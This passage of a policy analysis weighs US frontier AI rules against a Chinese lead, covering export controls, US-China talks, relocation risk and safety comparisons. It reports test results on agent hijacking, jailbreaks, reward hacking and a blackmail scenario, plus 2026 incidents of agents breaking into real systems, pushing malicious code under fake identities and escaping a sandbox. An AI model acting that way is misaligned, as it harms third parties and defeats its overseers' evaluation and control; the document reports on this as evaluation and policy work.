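The draft export controls are more specific. On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). The draft would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and would require licenses to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). The ministry says it wants to keep such tools away from non-state actors and malicious entities, and to keep AI under human control. Commercial motives probably matter too. In July, regulators were consulting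 Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting the transfer of advanced technology abroad, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

Whatever the motive, these controls limit where a technology can go but don't limit how fast a company may develop it at home, so they would slow Chinese AI progress very little. They do show that Beijing is willing to regulate a dangerous capability by name, which its content rules don't do.

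### The reply to Amodei

China's official response was hostile when Dario Amodei, an American executive, proposed a slowdown in September. Two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

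Amodei had asked for both cooperation with China and continued limits on its access to chips. The Global Times attacked the limits. Guo didn't directly address slowing down but, as quoted in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), called for the "open and inclusive development of AI." The episode is therefore better evidence of Beijing's view of export controls than of how it would answer a proposal for an equal slowdown. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, framed the difficulty from Beijing's side by asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wants it while restricting China's access to computing power.

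On this evidence, China may well adopt its own rules on incident reporting, testing and emergency response. These rules slow developers least, so the American lead would change little if China didn't match them. China's response matters most for a pause or a limit on computing power, and nothing Beijing published in 2026 suggests that it would accept either because the United States had.

### Talks since May

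Negotiation is the remaining way to get matching rules. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and the American side proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

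Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at the White House later that week. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that the American summary announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese summary added that AI must stay under human control. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) still describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

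Progress in the autumn was slow. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on November 10 that officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary, but the leaders announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

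None of this limits what either country may build. War on the Rocks calls the dialogue and the incident channel confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other, and notes that they include no enforcement or verification. Such measures can still be valuable. If AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure as OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, Beijing would need a way to learn that the attack wasn't deliberate. The talks also show American officials something of China's progress and weaknesses, which is why former officials told Chow that the talks serve American security.

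An agreement to slow down looks distant. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future." Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Xi asked in Shenzhen for closer coordination on AI risks, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology and would not allow it. Xi's request doesn't commit China to anything, but it makes it harder to claim that Beijing is the only obstacle.

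### Would a rule at home help the talks?

Some rules would help American negotiators. An incident channel needs a definition of "incident" and a well-informed official at each end, as the investor Stephen Wu pointed out before the Shenzhen meeting. A federal reporting law would supply an American definition and keep an American official informed. California already defines critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois soon will, but developers report them to the states. Bessent said in November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The United States will have more to share if its law requires such tests and its officials know how to run them.

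The United States also has a precedent for going first. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and an international ban followed within three years. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly expanded its weapons program. The episode supports both the hope that restraint can lead to a treaty and the fear that a rival will sign it and cheat.

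The main argument against going first is that China would benefit from slower American development without having to offer anything in return in a negotiation. Bessent said the American lead made the talks possible, and Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more room to approve them. A rule that visibly shrank the lead could make China less interested in a deal and Trump more nervous about one.

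This argument is strongest against a pause. Reporting and testing rules would barely reduce the American lead, so they give away almost no leverage. Even for stricter rules, American restraint may not be worth much in negotiations, because the complaints in Chinese statements are about chips and export controls, not the speed of American research. Washington can pass a safety law and still bargain with its chip controls.

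The United States could restrain its own developers and still press China to do the same by making its rule conditional, for example by setting a limit that loosens after a year unless China adopts a similar one. But this would work only if American officials could tell whether Chinese developers were complying, and the current talks provide no way to check.

### Reaching foreign developers through the market

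If China won't adopt a rule, the United States might still be able to impose it on Chinese companies that want American customers. The EU routinely regulates foreign companies this way. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and even to systems whose output people use in the EU.

Strict rules in a large market can also spread to places where the law doesn't apply. A company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to make two versions of its product. Other governments may then copy the rule. Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, and Chun and colleagues give the example of the Philippines, which put the right to be forgotten, a European privacy right, into its own data law.

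In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung concluded that parts of the EU's AI law would probably spread abroad, especially through large American technology companies. In their analysis, this effect is stronger when the market is large, companies can't easily leave it, the regulator is competent and separate versions are expensive to make. The last condition is a good fit for rules about how a company trains a model, since few companies would train a frontier model twice, but not for rules about what a finished model may say, since a company can add a filter for one country.

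By these criteria, an American rule would put little pressure on Chinese developers. Americans use many Chinese models, but they often download the weights or rent a copy from an American hosting company. The developer may earn nothing either way, so it has little to lose if the United States bars it from the American market.

The existing state laws may miss the leading Chinese models because they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their definitions depend on computing power and revenue, not nationality, so in principle they could cover a company as large as Alibaba. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026). It would cross the threshold only if Moonshot trained it on about 160 trillion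 tokens, roughly ten times what the company reported for its earlier model Kimi K2. Later stages of training add to the total, but Kimi K3 could easily fall short. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10^25 operations, which Kimi K3 would reach with 16 trillion tokens.

Congress could lower the threshold or make American hosting companies responsible for the models they offer. American courts can reach those companies, and a rule against hosting untested models would protect many ordinary customers. But it wouldn't slow research in Beijing or stop a criminal who had already downloaded the weights.

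### Reaching them through American technology

Controls on technology go further, because Chinese developers need American chips more than American customers. Two American rules apply even to goods made abroad. The de minimis rule covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, and the foreign direct product rule covers those made with controlled American technology or equipment. Geopolitechs credits these rules with keeping ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan from selling advanced chipmaking machines to Chinese customers. When Washington extended its chip controls in October 2023, Rhodium Group's *All in* described the policy as a bet that allies and industry would eventually go along with it.

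These controls deny a company technology but don't set rules for how it tests its models. Washington could make safety tests a condition of access, because under the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, the Commerce Department decides case by case whether Chinese companies may rent large amounts of American computing power abroad. Moonshot, which reportedly rents most of its training compute overseas, would find such an offer hard to refuse, but a developer that trains on Huawei chips could ignore it.

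Beijing would probably treat such conditions as another attempt at containment. It threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and it could revive the rare-earth controls it has held back under a trade truce. Washington's leverage will also shrink as China makes more of its own chips. For now, though, chip access is the only plausible way to impose an American safety rule on a Chinese frontier developer, and the United States hasn't tried to use it for that purpose.

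Open weights weaken both approaches. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can recall them or stop people from removing the model's safeguards. China's draft export controls wouldn't help either, because they would give nearly automatic approval to open-source releases and exempt technology that is already public. American chip controls can still delay the next Chinese model, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one.

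### What a developer would have to move

An American developer that wanted to escape a domestic rule would need somewhere abroad to train its models. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing power and China just over 14%, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Lebanon24's *في سباق القوى الكبرى على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. That leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries, much of it already in use. A commenter on *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* suggested Canada or Mexico as sites for large data centers, but expected Canada to follow American legislation if the United States pressed for it.

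New data centers take years to build and need cheap power. In April 2026 OpenAI paused a project in northeast England that would have housed between 8,000 and 31,000 AI chips. 周 reports that British industrial electricity costs about four times as much as American, that a grid connection takes three to eight years, and that OpenAI said it would proceed when energy costs and regulation were suitable. So a frontier developer did change its building plans partly because of regulation. But the project was an expansion abroad rather than a move out of the United States, and the obstacles it met illustrate how hard it would be to replace American capacity.

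The United States would still control developers' access to advanced chips if they moved abroad. The November rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore to avoid an American safety law could lose that exemption and need the US government's permission to buy the chips it trains on.

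A developer that left might also need permission to take its models. When the Commerce Department cut foreign nationals off from two of Anthropic's models in June, it treated access to a model as subject to export controls. If the government would do that over a weakness in a model's safeguards, it would be unlikely to let a company move the weights of its best models abroad to escape the law.

The need for American customers and investors would also discourage developers from leaving. A law that covers every model sold in the United States would still apply to a developer that left, unless it gave up its American customers, including the government. American tax law generally still treats a company as American if its old shareholders keep at least 80% of the new foreign parent. Frontier developers also need so much capital that they can't easily do without American investors, many of whom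 would worry about a company in open conflict with the US government.

### Companies that left or threatened to

The best-known recent move by an AI company was out of China. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 after raising money from the American venture firm Benchmark. It cut most of its Chinese staff and took a few dozen key engineers along. It could do this because it built its product on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and so had no large training clusters to leave behind. Manus was also moving closer to American capital and technology, which a developer fleeing an American rule would be leaving.

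The move did not put Manus out of Beijing's reach either. After Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025, China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with Chinese export laws. The ministry's October 2026 notice closes much of the gap for the listed technologies. Exporters must now register when a technology in China comes under foreign ownership or control, as well as when they sell or license it abroad.

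Cryptocurrency companies are a closer match in motive, since they said American regulators were driving them out. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of Coinbase, the largest American exchange, said in April 2023 that relocation was among the options. The company opened an exchange in Bermuda for customers outside the United States but kept its American business. A smaller exchange, Bittrex, closed its American operation that spring and blamed the regulatory climate, while an affiliate went on trading abroad. Coinbase stayed even though an exchange, which runs on software and licenses, can move far more easily than a company that depends on vast data centers.

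In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI still sells there.

| Case | What moved or might have moved | Resemblance to a frontier developer leaving the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, 2025 | Headquarters and key engineers | Weak; it trained no frontier models and moved toward American capital |
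| Coinbase, 2023 | Trading for foreign customers | Moderate in motive, weak in what it had to move |
| Bittrex, 2023 | American operation closed, foreign affiliate continued | Weak; it gave up its American customers |
| OpenAI in Europe, 2023 | Sales to one market | Strong in company, but it threatened to leave a market, not its home |
| OpenAI in England, 2026 | A planned data center | Strong for new construction, weak for headquarters |

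None of these companies moved a frontier training operation out of its home country. The cases suggest that threatening to leave can help a company even if it never leaves. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase in 2025, after a change of administration and heavy political spending by the industry. The threat to relocate was only a small part of that campaign, but legislators who believed it might have weakened a rule to keep a company that would have stayed anyway.

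It is more plausible that a developer would move some of its work abroad than that it would leave entirely. If the American rule applied only to training on American soil, a company could keep its headquarters in California and run a restricted experiment in a foreign data center. Congress could prevent this by applying the rule to American companies and their affiliates wherever they train. Individual researchers would be harder to keep, because they could join a foreign developer during a long pause, and their knowledge of how to train models would be far harder to control than a shipment of chips.

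## How American and Chinese developers compare on safety

If the United States adopts a rule that China doesn't match, the American lead will probably shrink. How much that matters depends partly on whether Chinese developers would handle the most powerful models less carefully than American developers do. Stein-Perlman's impression in 2023 was that the leading American developers were a lot safer. Researchers have since compared the two groups by testing their models and reviewing what the companies do.

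### Tests for misuse and hijacking

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes CAISI's September 2025 tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than American ones to follow these instructions. In one test, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send the user's login codes to an attacker 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models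 Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

CAISI has a political mandate to assess "adversary" AI, and the Commerce Secretary announced these results by declaring that "American AI dominates." But CAISI has also published favorable results for a Chinese model. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked Zhipu's model. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. DeepSeek's 94% is therefore a poor guide to Chinese models in general.

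GLM-5.2 did worse when the malice was less obvious, and it never refused to build a software attack when CAISI presented the work as a technical task. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured how willing the model was to answer and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

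CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and censorship but not misuse or hijacking. More recent figures for Moonshot come from Gray Swan, a security company that launched a public tracker of model safety in December 2026. Hidden instructions hijacked Kimi K3.1 Pro in 64.7% of Gray Swan's tests, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

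### Chinese models or open models?

An American model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, had the worst result in Gray Swan's hijacking tests, at 94.3%. Like Kimi K3.1 Pro, it has open weights. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Since nearly all leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, a difference between open and closed models can easily look like a difference between countries.

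CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 have the same problem. CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers add for public use, and the Chinese models without added filters, as they would run on a user's own computers. That is a fair test of what a criminal could use, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully each company trained its model. It may also understate the danger of open models, because users can retrain or alter them to remove their refusals.

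In Gray Swan's tests, reward hacking, in which a model games the grading instead of doing the task, varied more by company than by country. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of tests and Anthropic's best models in 4.1%, while Moonshot's and Zhipu's rates were in double figures. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7 were also among the worst, with rates of 62.8% and 50.9%, according to iAfrica. Both are closed American models, so open weights don't fully explain the high rates.

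Results can also change with the way testers run a model. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested models in a scenario that gave them an incentive to commit blackmail. Kimi K3 committed blackmail in 4% of runs through Moonshot's own service, but in 22% to 26% on another company's servers, with no outside filter and with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The rate was zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o and 98% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is one person's audit, and Kimi K3's output often mentioned being tested, so its behavior in real use could differ. Still, Kimi K3's rates were much closer to GPT-4o's than to those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other Chinese model.

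### What Kimi K3 could do, and what stopped it

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking:

| Result | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
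|---|---|---|---|
| Score on building software attacks (ExploitBench) | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 28.5 steps | 17 steps | 11 steps |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack.

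Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' outer filters to measure their full ability, so the scores overstate what the public can get from those models. An attacker therefore chooses between a stronger American model with filters and a weaker Chinese one with little protection against misuse. According to The Decoder, the British institute warns that open models with growing hacking ability create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

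The American lead has value even if Chinese developers aren't reckless, because while closed models are ahead, software makers have some months to fix the weaknesses those models find before anyone can download a model of similar ability. If open-weight Chinese models led, software makers would lose that time. In December 2026, after the government and several companies urged a rapid switch to new cryptography because of recent advances, thezvi warned in *AI #197* that new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences without a large American lead in closed models.

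The argument assumes that Chinese developers would release their best models without restricting them, but Moonshot has partly restricted one of its models. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026, it removed data related to cyberattacks from its training material. On the company's own test, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version trained with that data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It failed twice as often as that version but still did better than its predecessor. The effect of removing data should also last longer than that of teaching a model to refuse, since a user who wants the missing skills has to train the model further.

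Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability." Because American models are well ahead in hacking, this promise restricts the company very little today. It would matter most if Moonshot took the lead, the situation the China objection is about, but Moonshot could drop the promise at any time. The company announced the change a week after Beijing proposed restricting exports of AI hacking tools. It must have removed the data before then, but it may have expected such rules.

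### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess whether a developer has a plan for dangerous models and would stop if a test went badly, which tests of finished models can't show. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The risk assessment area covers how a company tests for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders check the results. The current harms area includes test scores, privacy and military use. The other four areas are safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety," which covers plans and research for keeping highly advanced AI under control.

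| Company | Country | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
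| Alibaba | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78, about a C-, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, about a D-. The gap is widest in risk assessment, where all three Chinese companies fail. It is much narrower in current harms, where Zhipu and Alibaba score higher than both Meta and xAI.

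Ten of the index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly. One of the ten is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company that did. The index also leaves out Moonshot, which makes China's strongest open-weight models. The index's evidence stops in early June 2026, before most of that year's accidents came to light.

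Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, which California requires of large developers. The Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own efforts. One criticism of them is "complete passivity" about the dangers of highly advanced AI. If this is right, Chinese companies might quickly become safer at Beijing's demand, but they are unlikely to go far beyond what it requires.

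Some Chinese institutions do study catastrophic risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, examines problems such as deception and agents that pick up bad behavior as they learn. It finds that reminding such agents to behave safely gives only superficial protection. But the report doesn't commit Alibaba or DeepSeek to anything. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe China's counterpart to the American and British testing institutes as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government, and that doesn't appear set up to test frontier models itself.

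American companies' safety frameworks are more detailed than Chinese companies', but they contain few firm limits. The Future of Life Institute found that they sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, in some cases because competitors might not pause too. Competition is therefore already reducing part of the safety advantage that the American lead is supposed to protect.

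### The American accidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, American models broke into real computer systems several times. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, and by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Meta's and Google's models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three in which Claude had broken into an organization's systems. It later disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine the records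 and interview employees, and says those employees could share confidential information.

The British institute saw worse behavior from the same company's model. In late July, it gave agents a hacking challenge 122 times, deliberately allowing internet access, with the developers' filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for one. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer spotted the code and refused it, and the institute found no resulting harm.

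Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, while Anthropic's own search found about one break-in for every 47,000 runs. Neither figure shows how often misbehavior happens in general. The institute's cases came mostly from one connected series of actions, and errors in the instructions made some of its tasks look impossible without breaking the rules. Most of Anthropic's runs may never have given Claude a real target to break into.

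Kimi K3 also got out of a test environment, but it did not hack anyone. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the American company Frontier Security was testing the model's defensive skills when it found an open internet connection and copied the answers from a public website. Ticong's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026) describes a dispute over whether to blame the model or Frontier Security's test setup. Frontier Security's chief executive argued that the incident was worrying because Kimi K3 lacks guardrails and anyone can use it.

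This doesn't show that Chinese models behave better. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records, and the British institute found others because American companies give it access to powerful models with the filters off. An American company discovered the Kimi K3 case. If Chinese developers have searched their own records this thoroughly, they haven't published the results. Chinese models were also less capable of breaking into systems, so the same tendency would have produced fewer successful attacks.

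The accidents are therefore weak evidence of how American and Chinese developers differ, but they do show that the American companies with the best grades had not reliably contained their most capable models. Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" the risks that Chinese projects would run is hard to reconcile with that record. American companies may still be better at finding and admitting failures, which is a safety advantage because companies have to know about a problem to fix it.

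### Dangerous even if it works

Many people who fear a Chinese lead would still fear it if Chinese AI were perfectly safe in the technical sense. A model that reliably does what its owner wants could help an authoritarian government watch its citizens, censor them and threaten its neighbors. Better alignment makes this problem worse because the government would no longer have to worry about the model failing to follow orders. Stein-Perlman considered the political harm smaller than the difference in safety, but Amodei gives it great weight. According to Bauschard, Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world.

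CAISI's tests support a modest part of this argument. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. If people around the world got their information from such models, Beijing could influence what they read. But that is much less than the military domination Amodei fears, and foreign users can choose other models.

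Bauschard wants the danger stated as a specific gap in ability. China would have a serious advantage if it could attack American infrastructure with AI and the United States couldn't detect the attack or recover from it, but not if it simply ranked higher on a general leaderboard. This test is useful for the political argument because it shifts attention from how many months ahead a country is to defenses, which Washington could strengthen while it regulates.

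Other critics reject the race as a way to make AI safe. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that competition won't govern frontier systems, but that technically credible institutions, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could. Such institutions can find dangerous behavior in models from either country, but they can't decide what a government does with a model that works as intended. The proposal therefore answers the technical argument better than the political one.

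Some people also worry about power being concentrated in American hands. President Macron objected that the US government could cut off the world's access to American models, and Brivael Le Pogam asked who would control the officials in charge of AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Obedient AI could take over much of their work in any country. Elections, courts and a free press make abuse harder in the United States than in China, but they work slowly, and a lead in AI does not strengthen them.

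The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all retreated from earlier bans on military applications. Anthropic did refuse to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, and lost the contract. But when asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. A developer's limits are weak protection if it can't see how its government uses the model.

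These criticisms show that an American lead doesn't remove the need for limits on whoever controls the AI, though they don't show that American and Chinese control would be equally bad. The state frontier laws do little to set such limits, because their definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover a leader who uses an obedient model to seize power.

### How American safety changes the calculation

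The less safe American developers are, the more a rule can reduce the risk of catastrophe, and the less an American lead protects against it. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a Chinese developer leads. Suppose also that a rule raises the chance of losing a three-month lead from 22.7% to 31.3%, as in the earlier example of a 1.5-month delay. The table shows what share of the risk under an American lead the rule must remove to be worthwhile. In the last column, Chinese control counts as an added harm equal to ten percentage points of catastrophe risk.

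| Chance of catastrophe if an American developer leads | Cut needed, counting only catastrophe | Cut needed, counting Chinese control as a harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 63% |
| 15% | 4% | 13% |

If American developers are fairly safe, a rule can't reduce risk much, and losing the lead to China makes the world much more dangerous. If they are nearly as dangerous as their Chinese rivals, even a small improvement in safety justifies the delay. The political argument increases the improvement needed in both cases, but by much less when American developers are unsafe. Someone who was confident in American safety before the summer of 2026 and is less confident now should therefore favor regulation more than they did, even if their view of China hasn't changed.

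It also matters which American company holds the lead. The gap between Anthropic and xAI on the safety index is two points, about twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages, and xAI scores below Zhipu and Alibaba. A lead held by a company like xAI would offer little protection from carelessness, so the case for a minimum standard that binds every American frontier developer is stronger.

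## How likely federal action is

Public opinion is the smallest obstacle to enacting a minimum standard for every American frontier developer. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technological rivalry with China, asked more than 3,000 American adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

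Majorities also favored regulation in 2026 surveys that used simpler questions. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% of Americans, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In an October survey cited by National Law Review, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation.

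Gallup's question is the most useful of these because it includes a drawback of the rules, slower progress. But a Chinese lead would be a worse drawback, and people might accept slower progress but not that. The question also paired safety with data security, so its supporters include people who worry about identity theft and have no opinion on rogue AI. People who favor regulation may not care enough to change their vote over it.

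The November 2026 election is better evidence that voters care about AI. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But this doesn't show support for frontier rules, because the question combined AI with data centers, which many voters know as a local dispute over electricity bills, water and land. The question also didn't cover what voters wanted done, so people who voted to protect a planned data center would have given the same answer as people who voted to stop it. The ballot measures that voters approved that day restricted construction, and none concerned how companies test their models.

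### Fights over state law

In 2025 the main fight over AI in Congress was about whether states could regulate it. That year's budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and offered no federal safety rules in exchange. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, while Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House. Opposition was weaker than the count suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's chief advocate, voted to remove it once it had clearly failed. The vote is also weak evidence of support for federal rules, since senators who wanted strict regulation and senators who wanted Washington to stay out of the matter both had reason to vote for removal.

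Supporters of preemption tried again with the annual defense bill, which often carries unrelated measures because Congress nearly always passes it. Congressional leaders left preemption out after resistance from both parties, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026).

President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast reports. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband program. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would displace many state AI laws but let states keep enforcing general laws against fraud and harm to children.

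The White House also opposed a frontier AI bill from its own party, Utah's HB 286. In February it told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which closely resembled California's SB 53, had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Defying the White House on AI evidently didn't keep him from winning, though one local race proves little.

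The Utah letter matters for federal prospects because HB 286 would hardly have slowed anyone. If the administration objected to the bill's requirements, it would probably object to them in a federal law too. But it may have objected mainly to a state imposing them, and so might accept a federal version.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It combined frontier safety rules with measures on research, cybersecurity, fraud and jobs. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

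Critics focused on that provision. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed it. The AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, also opposed it. Some conservatives disliked it too. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Ted Lieu and the other Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

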